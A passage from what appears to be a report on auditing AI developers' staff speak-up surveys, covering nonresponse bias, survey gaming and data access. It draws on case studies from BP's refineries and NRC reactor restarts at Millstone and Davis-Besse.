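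If this pattern held at the developer with 1,000 staff, about 120 of the 400 nonrespondents might be active and 280 passive. Even if none of the 120 were comfortable raising concerns, and the 280 were as comfortable as the respondents, the true share would be about 70%, which is much closer to the reported 80% than the lower bound of 48% is. But much of this research used students, who have no manager to fear. An engineer who meant to finish the survey might also close it when she reaches the question about going over her manager's head, and she would count as passive even though fear stopped her.

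Nonrespondents can hold views similar to those of respondents. Thompson and Surface (2007), in *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, found this to be broadly true of military and civilian workers asked to complete an online climate survey. Some nonrespondents had not completed it because they were uncomfortable with the online format.

Some respondents are counted in the company's results but not in their team's, because they leave out the details that place them in a group. Borg, Braun and Baumgärtner (2008), in *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys*, warn that this tends to make results for parts of a company look too optimistic compared with the company-wide result. Suppose all twelve dangerous-capability testers answer and four say they are uncomfortable. If three of those four leave the question about their team blank, the share of the team recorded as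 comfortable is 8 out of 9 (89%) instead of 8 out of 12 (67%). The auditor should therefore ask how many respondents gave no team and how they answered. Personal survey links prevent the problem, but responses are then no longer fully anonymous.

### Survey fatigue

Survey fatigue is people's declining willingness to answer surveys, or to answer them carefully, as they receive more requests. An experiment in the 2017 US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey provides some of the most direct evidence on why staff stop answering. Lewis (2020), in *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey*, describes how the survey team added a link to the invitations of 112,576 randomly chosen employees. Employees considering not taking part could click it to opt out of further reminders, but first had to give a main reason.

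| Main reason for opting out | Share of 485 people |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the results to change anything in my workplace | 29.2% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 24.0% |
| Too busy | 15.2% |
| Too many survey requests | 10.3% |

In a follow-up of nonrespondents to the 2004 survey, 46.9% said they were too busy, 9.5% that nothing would change and 6.7% that they were worried about confidentiality. Some of the shift between 2004 and 2017 may come from the method, since the 2004 study let people answer in their own words and the 2017 study offered a list. The 485 nonrespondents who gave reasons make up less than 1% of those in the experiment who did not complete the survey. They resembled the other nonrespondents in gender, supervisory status and several other respects, but this doesn't show that the two groups had the same reasons.

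Frequent surveys seem to reduce response less than one might expect. Only a tenth of those who opted out blamed the number of surveys. OPM, which ran the federal survey, also surveys its own staff every quarter. Its director reported in OPM's *Time for a Check-up* that the response rate for these quarterly surveys started at 36%, rose to 66% and then fell to 56%. One agency's figures can't isolate the effect of survey fatigue, but they show that response did not fall with every round.

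There is less evidence on how survey length affects response. The list of reasons for opting out did not include length, although some people who said they were too busy might have answered a shorter survey. The NHS Staff Survey's summary scores draw on 85 questions, and about half of those invited still take part. A developer could test the effect of length by sending a shorter version to a random half of its staff and comparing the response rates and how many people give up partway through.

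Lack of visible action is the best-supported cause of survey fatigue, with evidence from the opt-out experiment and from the employees studied in 2000. Spitzmüller and Glenn also expect staff to stop answering when earlier surveys led to nothing, but they present this as a proposal for others to test. Lewis points out that the problem is hard to avoid with an annual survey, because managers need months to analyse the results and agree on changes, and the next survey may arrive before anyone notices a difference. This cause of fatigue is the most troublesome for an audit, because people who expect no action on a survey probably expect none on a safety concern either. If they don't respond, the survey would overstate the share of staff who expect safety concerns to be acted on.

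### Response rates in the NHS and the US government

The NHS (2026) national briefing reports that 766,285 people answered the NHS Staff Survey in autumn 2025, a response rate of 49%, down from 51% a year earlier. At NHS England, the body the survey is run for, 66% of staff completed it. The other 34% could all have answered the same way, so the bounds on any percentage for its whole staff are 34 points apart, although NHS England (2026) said the results gave it a solid understanding of what it needed to improve.

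The US federal survey had a response rate of 45.5% in 2017 and about 41% in both 2018 and 2024. Among OPM's own staff, 58.7% responded in 2018, according to OPM's *2018 Employee Survey Results*. In 2024, the last year OPM ran the survey, it received 674,000 responses.

OPM cancelled the 2025 survey, the first time it had done so since the survey began in 2002. About 317,000 employees left the government that year, according to OPM data cited in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Press OPM for Details on 2026 FEVS*. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran the Public Service Viewpoint Survey as a substitute. It had no staff lists and warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years. FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissed the substitute survey, saying its response rate was 0.5%. That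 figure is the share of the whole workforce that answered, not the share of those invited. His caution was still reasonable because the respondents were volunteers, as in the opt-in surveys of AI insiders.

The requirement that agencies run their own surveys, which Kupor announced in July 2026, became final in November, and agencies have until the end of the year to comply, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends as OPM tells agencies to run their own* (2026). OPM's ten proposed questions include one on whether employees can report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, but OPM dropped job satisfaction. Agencies may survey everyone or a sample, and may use anonymous or personal links. The Federal News Network commentary *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (2026) argues that this freedom will make the results impossible to compare.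 Many agencies have also lost the analysts who would do the work, according to a former OPM official quoted in Federal News Network's *OPM’s overhauls to FEVS pose both opportunities and risks, workforce experts say* (2026).

Whelan (2015), in *Response Rates in 21st Century Organizational Survey Research*, combined many studies and proposed a benchmark response rate of 51% for surveys in organisations. An AI developer with a response rate of 60% or 70% would be doing better than most, but it would still need to show who did not respond.

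### Careless answers

Some people answer without reading the questions, perhaps because a manager pressed them to take part. If 60 of the 600 respondents tick a five-point scale at random, about 24 of them will choose "agree" or "strongly agree". If 80% of the other 540 agree, the reported share falls to 76%. If the 60 instead tick "agree" for every question, it rises to 82%.

As with the crosswise model, careless answers distort the result more when the question is about something rare. Suppose 2% of careful respondents say that someone punished them for raising a concern. If 30 of the 600 respondents answer "yes" or "no" at random, the reported figure will be about 4.4%, and more than half of the "yes" answers will come from those 30 people.

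Analysts have several ways to find such people, none of them conclusive:

- An attention check tells respondents which option to choose, such as "Please select 'disagree' here." Someone who answers at random has a one in five chance of passing one check and a one in 25 chance of passing two.
- A very short completion time suggests that someone did not read the questions. Recording times may worry people about their anonymity, however.
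- A long run of identical answers is suspicious if it includes statements with opposite meanings.
- Contradictory answers can reveal carelessness, provided the statements really do conflict. An engineer can consistently say that her team welcomes doubts about a test and that people who question a release date pay for it later.

Survey answers that look careless may come from fear or anger. A frightened employee may tick the most favourable answer to every question to get the survey over with, and a furious one may tick the least favourable. Excluding only the uniformly unfavourable responses would raise the company's score. The analyst should set the exclusion rules before seeing the answers, apply them equally to favourable and unfavourable responses, and report the results with and without the excluded people. In a team of twelve, it is better to exclude nobody and note the doubtful answers.

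### People who never receive the questionnaire

A response rate covers only people on the invitation list. Suppose the developer invited its 1,000 employees, but not the 200 contractors it used in the past year or the 100 employees who left during that time. Any of them might have noticed a shortened test. The company can still truthfully report a response rate of 60%. But if the auditor wants to know about everyone who worked there, the comfortable respondents make up 480 of 1,300 people, and the bounds widen from 48% and 88% to 37% and 91%.

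Eligibility rules determine who can answer a survey. According to Picker, the charity that coordinates the NHS staff survey, the 2025 round covered staff employed on 1 September, including those who were suspended, on parental leave or on sick leave of up to a year. It excluded subcontractors' employees and people on longer sick leave. Temporary staff who work only through a hospital's own pool of shift workers had a separate survey. The 2017 federal survey covered only permanent employees with at least six months' service.

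Including suspended staff matters in a speak-up survey because a company may suspend someone who has just raised a concern. An invitation sent to a work account may never reach someone who is suspended or on leave, so the survey firm needs a private address or phone number for them. Contractors who test models or review model outputs also need an invitation, since they may fear losing their contract more than employees fear dismissal.

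The most important people missing from the survey are those dismissed after raising a concern, but there are probably too few of them to change a percentage noticeably. Including one such person among 1,000 staff would change the score by a tenth of a percentage point, yet everyone on the team may have concluded from the dismissal that raising concerns is risky. An auditor should find out how many such cases there were and speak to the people dismissed instead of adding them to an average.

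### Checks an auditor can run

Published research sets a low standard for analyzing nonresponse. *The Reporting of Nonresponse Analyses in Survey Research* (2007) found that fewer than a third of survey studies reported any such analysis. *Understanding and Dealing With Organizational Survey Nonresponse* (Rogelberg and Stanton, 2007) recommends combining several checks, which makes sense because each misses different things. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) allows one to two weeks for nonresponse analysis when response is low or varies a lot between units.

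The auditor can start by comparing the invitation list with the payroll and the list of contractors, then look at the response rate in each team. If 60% of the company answered but only four of the twelve dangerous-capability testers did, the auditor should ask why. Chance alone would produce a rate that low in about 6% of teams of twelve, or about three teams in fifty. The testers' low rate still deserves attention, because the auditor named them as a critical team beforehand.

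Spitzmüller and Glenn note that companies now hold data on performance, promotions and absence, which could be used to compare people who answered with people who did not. The comparison could show, for example, whether people passed over for promotion were less likely to answer. It requires a record of who took part, so they suggest that only an independent research team should hold that record.

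Comparing early and late respondents takes less work. If 84% of first-week respondents are comfortable raising concerns but only 68% of those who answered after the last reminder are, people who never answered may be less comfortable still. Finding no such difference is only weak reassurance about people who never answered, because late respondents did eventually answer. *Early versus Later Respondents in Intranet-based, Organizational Surveys* (Borg and Tuten, 2003) found that job satisfaction was unrelated to when people answered in two online employee surveys.

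A short follow-up of nonrespondents can narrow the bounds. Suppose an outside firm picks 80 of the 400 nonrespondents at random and asks them only whether they are comfortable raising concerns. Forty reply, and 20 of those say yes. Depending on what the other 40 think, between 25% and 75% of the sample is comfortable. If that range holds for all 400, the true share for the company is between 58% and 78%, before allowing for sampling error, instead of between 48% and 88%. The firm could also ask why people did not answer, but Spitzmüller and Glenn warn that nonrespondents tend to give polite reasons such as lack of time.

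An opt-out link would reach fewer people. In the federal experiment, about 1.5% of employees clicked the link, which would be 15 people in a company of 1,000. It may still be worth adding, because 54% of those who clicked went on to take the survey. Most of them had seen a last appeal that addressed their objection, such as a list of confidentiality protections.

Weighting corrects for groups that answered less often by counting each of their answers more heavily. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 staff work on safety and security. Sixty of them answered, and 30 (50%) are comfortable raising concerns. Of the other 800 staff, 540 answered and 450 (83%) are comfortable. The unweighted result is 80%. Weighting the safety and security staff to match their one-fifth share of the workforce lowers it to 77%, and each of their 60 answers then represents more than three people.

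This correction assumes that the 140 safety staff who did not answer resemble the 60 who did. If they stayed silent because they were more afraid, 77% is still too high. The NHS weights its national results for each hospital trust's size and mix of occupations, but no company can weight for fear, because personnel files don't record it. The auditor should also ask for the unweighted counts.

Exit surveys reach some of the people whom the staff survey misses. People may answer cautiously on their last day because they may still need a reference or be negotiating over their shares. An outside firm could ask them again a few months later, using the same questions as the staff survey and explaining what any agreement they signed allows them to say. Leavers may exaggerate, and those who left angry may be the most likely to reply. But if several former testers independently describe the same shortened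 test, the auditor can look for evidence of it in the logs, even if few of their colleagues replied.

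## Who should run the survey, and what should the auditor see?

A company can run its own speak-up survey, hire a survey firm, let the auditor check the answers, or leave the survey to the auditor. The choice affects who could alter the result and what employees think will happen to their answers.

### Four arrangements

The table shows who controls each part of the survey. The last row is conjecture.

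| | Company runs it and shows a summary | Survey firm paid by the company runs it | Auditor reviews the company's survey and raw responses | Auditor designs and runs its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Company | Company, with the firm's advice | Company, but the auditor can see changes | Auditor |
| Timing | Company | Company | Company, unless they agreed on a date | Auditor |
| Invitation list | Company | Company supplies it | Company, but the auditor can check it | Auditor, from the company's staff records |
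| Excluded answers | Company | Firm, perhaps under the company's rules | Company or firm, but the auditor can restore them | Auditor |
| Reporting | Company | Company decides what to pass on | Auditor reports its own calculations | Auditor |
| What staff may believe | Managers can read the answers | Depends on whether they trust the firm | The auditor can read the answers, and perhaps managers can too | Managers can't read the answers, but the auditor might reveal something |

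The US Department of Energy has tried most of these arrangements at its nuclear sites, where contractors' employees do most of the work. *Department of Energy* (2016), a US Government Accountability Office report for three senators, compares the results. In 2012 and 2013, outside experts surveyed staff at five sites for independent reviews. Response rates were 81% to 92% in three of the surveys, and 62% and 68% in the other two. At four of the sites, only 60% to 70% of the contractor employees who answered agreed that management does not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns.

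The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Evaluation of Line Self-Assessments of Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2014) examined the quality of self-assessments by contractors and the department's own offices at twelve sites. According to GAO, the department's oversight office found that people with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires. Some questions were leading, and others asked about two things at once. Some staff had to log in through a screen warning that their activity might be monitored. Several self-assessment reports explained away bad results or left them out of the summary, the part senior managers were most likely to read.

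GAO concluded that many of the self-assessments overstated how open the sites were. The sites and questions differed, so the comparison was not an experiment. The oversight office attributed some of the problems to inexperience and poor guidance. A company can therefore overstate its openness in a survey without meaning to.

A survey firm brings experience but still works for its client. In 2012, the department hired a consultant to survey staff at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State. The first attempt failed because someone discovered that answers could be linked to participants. After the second, the consultant destroyed the written comments before anyone had fully analysed them, possibly to protect anonymity. Officials told GAO that the consultant's summary of the comments was of little use for judging whether staff could raise concerns. GAO does not name the consultant. EurekaFacts'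 *2012 Hanford Climate Survey Report* promises "statistical methods to ensure validity of all employee responses", but an auditor given that assurance still has to ask what happened during the survey.

The department has since relied largely on the third arrangement, in which its oversight office reviews the surveys that contractors run. A 2020 summary of eight assessments had found that the quality of the surveys and of their interpretation was among the things that varied most between sites (Department of Energy, 2023). The office then began a series of follow-up reviews, including one at Sandia National Laboratories (Department of Energy, *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation*, 2024) and one in Idaho (Department of Energy, 2024).

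GAO had asked for something closer to the fourth arrangement, with an independent third party designing and running the evaluation. Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the investigation, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* that "the contractor should not be assessing themselves." GAO credits the department with substantial progress but still lists the recommendation as partially addressed.

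An auditor who reviews a company's survey can correct a calculation, but can't recover an honest answer from an engineer who thought her manager would read it, and has no answers to questions the company never asked. Running a separate survey solves both problems, at least if staff trust the auditor.

Homewood and colleagues point out that even independent auditors want to keep large clients, which may make their reviews too favourable. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay for audits at their third level of assurance. Independent surveyors also make mistakes. In 2014, the Energy Department's oversight office asked staff at a Hanford waste treatment plant whether management tolerated retaliation. In 2015, it asked them to rate a statement that management did not tolerate it. The change, which officials said was inadvertent, reversed the meaning of the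 scale and made the two years hard to compare.

For an AI developer, the third arrangement would be a reasonable minimum, with the auditor agreeing to the questions, date and invitation list before the survey opens. The auditor could also run its own short survey of the teams that test models or protect their weights, especially if interviews suggest that those teams distrust the company's survey. The company could then leave the speak-up questions out of the version it sends to those teams, so that they don't have to answer them twice.

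### How scores can rise while the climate stays the same

When the Hanford survey was repeated, participants told a contractor employee who had helped design it that some managers were pressing staff for favourable answers. GAO's account is second-hand and doesn't show how much the pressure affected the results. A manager can apply pressure without asking anyone to lie, for example by reminding her team that last year's low score led to a month of workshops. In the earlier example, 56 of 280 respondents did not agree that they could question a test. If pressure led 30 of them to tick "agree", the company's score would rise from 80% to 91%.

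An auditor can look for coaching by reading the messages managers sent about the survey. The questionnaire could also end with "Did anyone try to influence how you answered?" Some people will be afraid to say yes, so a low count is weak evidence that no coaching took place, but several people in one department saying yes would be a reason to investigate.

A company can also drop a question that lowers its score. Suppose its speak-up score is the average of five items with 85%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 50% favourable answers, and the last asks about going over a manager's head. The score is 75%. Dropping that item raises it to 81% with the same answers. The company might have a legitimate statistical reason, since researchers sometimes drop items that correlate poorly with the rest.

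Timing could have a similar effect. Staff may answer more favorably just after a bonus than just after the company has released a model over the safety team's objections. GAO gives no example of anyone choosing a flattering date, so this risk is inferred from the incentives. Fixing the date a year ahead would help, but management also controls when it pays bonuses and announces bad news. Another option is to divide the staff at random into four groups and survey one each quarter. At a company of 1,000 with a response rate of 60%, each quarterly survey would get 150 responses, enough to estimate a score of 80% to within about 6 points. However, results for small teams would take a year to accumulate.

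A company can interpret even an accurate percentage generously. In the contractor's 2012, 2013 and 2014 surveys at the Hanford plant, between 63% and 74% of respondents agreed that they could raise concerns without fear of the consequences, and the contractor drew positive conclusions. In the independent 2014 survey, between 72% and 80% agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, but the oversight office marked the area as needing attention. The surveys asked different questions, but the contractor and the office also judged the results by different standards. An auditor and a company should agree on what would count as a poor result before either sees the answers.

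Tying managers' pay to scores would strengthen all these incentives. If a manager earns a bonus when 80% of her team answer favourably, and seven of her ten staff did so last year, she needs one more favourable answer. She can probably guess who the other three are. She could listen to their concerns, but it may be quicker to pressure one of them or arrange a transfer.

Homewood and colleagues suggest bonuses for compliance as a remedy for self-censorship. A bonus for something the auditor can check in the records, such as investigating every reported concern within two weeks, would be safer than one for a survey score. Managers could still rush the investigations, but the bonus would give them no reason to coach their staff's survey answers.

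### When the result counts towards compliance

A company that uses a survey only to find its own problems has little reason to inflate the score, but that changes when a good score also helps to show compliance. Under the EU code, for example, a bad result could leave the company without a piece of evidence it wanted to show the AI Office. The managers who would bear that loss often also choose the survey's questions and date.

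Because the survey is optional, a company can run one and cite it only if the result is good, or run several and cite the best. Suppose 40 people on a safety team answer four surveys in a year, and their underlying score is 70% throughout. If chance affects each survey independently, the best of the four will typically be about 77%. The auditor should therefore ask for every survey from the past year, including any the company cancelled or never reported, and use the survey firm's invoices to check that the list is complete.

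Brundage and colleagues want to standardise terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and to protect audit criteria from gaming. In surveys, preventing gaming conflicts with the need to keep questions the same from year to year, because managers can coach staff on questions they already know. A compromise would be to keep a fixed core of questions and add a few that the auditor reveals only when the survey opens. If answers to the fixed questions improve but answers to new questions on the same subject do not, coaching is one possible explanation.

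The auditor can also reduce the incentive by giving the company credit for running the survey under agreed rules and responding to the results. A developer that found that its testers were afraid and dealt with the cause would then do better than one with a high score it could not explain.

### Testing the company's data

An auditor can apply the accuracy and completeness tests in AS 1105, the American financial auditing standard, to a company's survey data.

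AS 1105 also covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor, such as a results file from a survey firm. Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that should prevent changes. The PCAOB (2025) applies this requirement to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For a survey, the easiest test is to get the file directly from the firm and compare it with the company's copy.

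When a company engages a specialist, the PCAOB requires auditors to assess the specialist's skill and whether the company can significantly influence the specialist's judgment. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence must be. An auditor could apply the same test to a survey firm by reading its contract, which should show whether the company approves the questions, whether it can stop the firm from reporting a result, and whether the firm also sells it other services.

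Next, the auditor obtains the invitation list, preferably from the system that sent the invitations, and matches it to the staff register for the same date. The auditor has to check both ways, because starting from the register reveals people the company left out, while starting from the list reveals duplicates and people who don't work there. Even a small gap can matter a great deal, for example if the list omits 40 of the 1,000 people on the register and 12 of those 40 run dangerous-capability tests.

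The auditor then compares the number of raw responses with the number in the report. Suppose the company reports that 480 of 600 respondents (80%) are comfortable raising concerns, but the firm's system holds 623 completed questionnaires. If all 23 excluded people answered unfavourably, including them lowers the score to 77%. The company may have had a good reason to exclude them, but the auditor needs to see the exclusion rule and the date it was adopted.

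In AS 1105, recalculation means checking the arithmetic, and reperformance means independently repeating a procedure that the company carried out. For a survey, an auditor should do both, starting from the raw responses and the questionnaire without using the company's spreadsheet. The auditor's score can differ greatly from the company's even when nobody has made an arithmetical error. Suppose 420 of 600 people agree that the company would investigate their concern, 105 disagree or are neutral, and 75 choose "don't know". The score is 70% if the company counts everyone and 80% if it leaves out the "don't knows".

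Reversed items need particular care. On a five-point scale, an average of 1.8 on "People here who question a release date pay for it later" becomes 4.2 after reversal. Skipping the reversal or applying it twice would make a safe team look frightened. The Energy Department's oversight office had to reverse its 2014 scores this way before comparing them with those from 2015.

The auditor should also compare the answer options, question order and introduction in questionnaires from different years, as well as the wording of the questions. Staff may answer differently if last year's introduction promised that an outside firm would hold their answers and this year's doesn't mention it. A timeline of bonuses, dismissals and model releases would help the auditor judge whether the survey's timing affected the results.

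Finally, the auditor should read all the comments from the teams it named in advance and compare them with the company's summary. AS 1105 warns that auditors can't project results from specially selected items onto the rest, and comments need similar caution because employees choose whether to write them. If 9 of 60 comments mention fear of a manager, that doesn't mean 15% of staff are afraid. But if two comments describe the same shortened test, the auditor can ask for that test's log.

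None of these tests can detect false answers from frightened staff.

### Terms of access to raw responses

A company may have good reasons for refusing to hand over the raw responses. The most serious is that staff answered under a promise about who would see their answers, and showing them to anyone else would break it. Employees can lose confidence in such promises quickly. When a contractor at the department's Savannah River Site surveyed 97 employees, one asked whether the electronic folder for completed surveys would protect their anonymity. The response rate dropped within hours of the launch, and only 18 people answered. The contractor thought concerns about anonymity might have contributed.

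For future surveys, the company can tell staff about the auditor's access before they answer. If the promise made for a past survey ruled out that access, the auditor should not see individual records. Instead, the firm that holds them could run the auditor's calculations and return only totals for large groups. Brundage and colleagues describe early trials of a related idea, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware for evaluations that protected both sides' information, though only on small systems outside production. A survey firm would not need such hardware to run the auditor's code on a spreadsheet.

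Data protection is a reason to limit what the auditor receives, because even responses without names can be personal data. The auditor needs names to check the invitation list but not to analyse the answers, so different people should do these two jobs. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar practice in company mergers, where "clean teams" see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

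Lawyers may object that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the survey data and use a comment about a shortened test as evidence of negligence. Moving the data to an outside firm doesn't prevent this, since courts can order third parties to produce documents. Homewood and colleagues note that having a law firm conduct the review can protect sensitive communications and findings in many jurisdictions. But a company could then reveal only favourable findings, which would defeat the purpose of the audit.

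It is better to collect as little identifying information as possible and set a deletion date before the survey opens. The company would have to suspend deletion if it expected a lawsuit, because destroying relevant evidence could leave it worse off. If the company investigated the concerns it learned about, that would also weaken a later claim that it ignored them.

Leaks are also a danger, because a leaked survey file could show a manager which of her staff said they feared her. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One.

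An independent data holder and a secure analysis room would reduce this risk. The data holder, which could be the survey firm or a university, keeps the responses and gives the company only results that meet the minimum reporting size. The auditor works in the data holder's room on an offline computer, and the data holder's staff check every table before it leaves the room. Homewood and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as logging which files reviewers open and escorting reviewers on the premises. The escort should not come from the audited company, because the escort would see which team's answers the auditor was reading.

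The auditor, the company and the data holder should sign a protocol before the survey opens. It should fix the questions, dates, invitation rules, exclusions and calculations, and list the teams the auditor will examine separately. It should also state who may read comments and what happens if one describes an immediate danger, because the auditor can't ignore a warning about a model due for release the next day. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to specify permitted uses and penalties for misuse, with independent mediation to settle disputes quickly. Without mediation, a dispute over survey data could last until the auditor's report is due.

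The first page of the questionnaire should give staff a short version of these terms. It should state who holds their answers, that the auditor can analyse individual records without names but nobody at the company can, when the data holder will delete the answers, and that a court could order disclosure. This may put some people off answering, but a vaguer promise would mislead the people who do answer. If the company or the auditor later wants wider access, the new terms should apply only to the next survey.

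## What did such surveys show when investigators used them in other industries?

Investigators in oil refining, nuclear power and aviation have used staff surveys to find out whether people felt able to report hazards. They usually also had interviews and documents, and sometimes inspected equipment, so their cases show what a survey can add and what it can miss.

### BP's refineries after Texas City

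On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture and oversight at its US refineries. BP set up and paid for an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, nevertheless called the resulting review thorough and independent (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

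The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concentrated on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. It found no suitable questionnaire, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements. A survey firm, International Survey Research, ran the survey at all five refineries in May 2006, on paper and online, and promised not to report on any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) answered.

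The table shows some of the results. The third column covers employees in nine kinds of job with some exposure to process hazards. The last two columns show how many operators (who run the equipment) and how many operations managers said they could not challenge refinery management on process safety without fear of the consequences.

| Refinery | Response rate | Culture encourages raising concerns | Operators who fear challenging management | Operations managers who fear it |
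|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 74% | 95% | 14% | 10% |
| Whiting | 65% | 87% | 16% | 5% |
| Carson | 67% | 86% | 21% | 8% |
| Texas City | 76% | 72% | 43% | 22% |
| Toledo | 71% | 67% | 52% | 24% |

The refineries averaged 81% on the general question about culture, but that average alone would have hidden a 28-point gap between Cherry Point and Toledo. Toledo scored lower than Texas City, where the explosion had happened, so a review of Texas City alone would have missed the lowest-scoring refinery. Texas City also had the highest response rate, which is another reason not to treat a high response rate as a sign of a healthy climate.

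Answers varied as much by rank as by location. At Texas City, 23% of operators said the culture did not encourage people to raise concerns, compared with 7% of operations managers and 29% of full-time health, safety, security and environment staff. The latter were the least positive of the groups the panel reported at that refinery. They resemble an AI developer's safety staff in that looking for problems is part of their job.

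The answers also depended on whom people would have to challenge. At Toledo, 25% of operators feared the consequences of challenging their supervisor, but 52% feared those of challenging refinery management. Among contractors at all five refineries, the figures were 11% and 38%. A survey with questions only about supervisors would have suggested that few contractors were afraid to challenge those above them.

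The panel had no results from other companies or earlier years to compare with these. It generally treated more than 80% favourable answers as a positive result, and thought that unfavourable answers from about 20% of a group deserved attention from BP's management. It reasoned that a score good enough for a job satisfaction survey might not be good enough when the subject is catastrophic accidents. The panel based these thresholds on its judgement of how much was at stake, not on accident data.

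Some of the published percentages also came from very few people. Among Toledo's maintenance technicians, 38% said the culture did not encourage raising concerns, and 25%, 31%, 44%, 50% and 56% gave unfavourable answers to other questions. The panel had promised not to report on groups smaller than 15, and it said only that this group had fewer than 25 respondents. If everyone in the group answered these questions, 16 is the only size in that range that fits all six percentages, so the 38% was six people. Their manager could have worked this out too, so the panel came close to revealing how a small group answered even though it kept its promise.

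The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents, while technical consultants examined the refineries' safety systems. No representative of BP or the union attended the interviews with hourly workers, but a BP lawyer attended those with senior refinery managers.

The interviews helped explain the scores. Many hourly workers at Texas City and Toledo, and some at Whiting, said people sometimes kept quiet because they feared repercussions or thought the refinery would do nothing. Some said people who raised problems got a reputation as troublemakers and were given less attractive work. BP had a confidential hotline, but it received only two process safety concerns from the US refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted it was anonymous.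 The panel concluded that a well-known and trusted hotline would have received far more reports.

Many hourly workers at Toledo said that BP had slashed the maintenance budget, but managers denied it, and documents indicated that the budget had risen since 2002. The panel said it did not treat survey answers as facts, partly because some respondents might lack first-hand knowledge. The workers' mistaken belief was still informative because it showed how little they trusted or heard from management.

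BP agreed to adopt all the panel's recommendations, including five years of independent monitoring, according to The Independent. The panel also published its questionnaire. Two years later, 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list answered a survey about the panel's work. They knew the report and thought it applied beyond BP, but indicated that few organisations had used the questionnaire (*The impact of the BP baker report*).

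The Texas City refinery had hired a consultancy, Telos, to survey staff about the site's culture. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, Telos reported a strong sense among staff that a lack of resources contradicted the site's commitment to safety. The plant manager's summary mentioned concern about the condition of the equipment. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

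Two months was too little time to rebuild the refinery or change its culture, but in 2003 BP's own auditors had already listed the site's blame culture among its most important gaps. The panel found that the refinery's plans to improve its safety culture had been largely ineffective. An auditor who finds a bad survey result should therefore ask for the previous survey's results and find out what management did about them.

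### Surveys as a condition for restarting a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "safety conscious work environment" for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with management or the NRC without fear of retaliation. At two nuclear plants, the NRC made this kind of environment a factor in deciding whether a shut-down reactor could restart.

At Millstone in Connecticut, the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to have an independent third party oversee it. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the choice. The consultants, the company and NRC staff then held about a dozen public meetings near the site. Letting the company propose an overseer but requiring the regulator's consent is a useful compromise between the arrangements for AI developers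 discussed earlier.

In August 1997, the consultants told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that 100% of the workers they had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, objected that this implied the workers felt free to take concerns to the company. The NRC replied that the figure covered all the options workers had for raising concerns.

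A worker who would report a fault to the regulator but never to her manager, perhaps because she was afraid of her manager, counted towards the 100%. It was reassuring that the interviewees were willing to tell somebody, but the owner still had to create an environment in which they would tell the company. Since everyone gave the favourable answer, the figure also could not show which departments had more difficulty than others.

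The NRC did not rely on this figure. Its staff treated the work environment and the employee concerns programme as issues to resolve before Unit 3 could restart, and the commission asked them for a clear analysis and a summary of the NRC's independent work (NRC (1998)). In May 1998, the commission agreed that the company had improved both enough to support a restart, on condition that Little Harbor continued its oversight (NRC (1999)). In later slides, the NRC reported that employees felt comfortable raising concerns, but warned that planned changes at the plant could affect this. The NRC also considered a proposal in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations* (Thompson (1997)) to use the complaints it received from workers as another indicator.

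The other plant was Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC identified the organisation's effectiveness and human performance as one of the principal causes. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), surveyed its staff about the work environment in August 2002, March 2003 and November 2003.

The overall results improved. Favourable answers to one question rose from 67% in the first survey to 84% in the next and 88% in the last, according to charts that FENOC (2003) showed the regulator. The company presented its conclusions at a public-oversight meeting on December 3, but the NRC asked for more information on December 19. Its inspectors then saw in the detailed results that several key parts of the organisation had answered some questions more negatively than in March. The regulator's oversight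 panel therefore ordered a follow-up inspection, even though the NRC (2004) had concluded that the company's measures were having a positive effect overall. The company-wide results alone would not have justified that inspection, because gains elsewhere can offset a decline in one critical group, as in the earlier example of the dangerous-capability testers.

Besides the survey, the NRC's inspectors reviewed the company's internal assessment, an assessment by outsiders and the tools that managers used to monitor the work environment (NRC (2004)). The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, but in August it completed another inspection to check whether the company had dealt with the problems the November survey had revealed (NRC (2004)).

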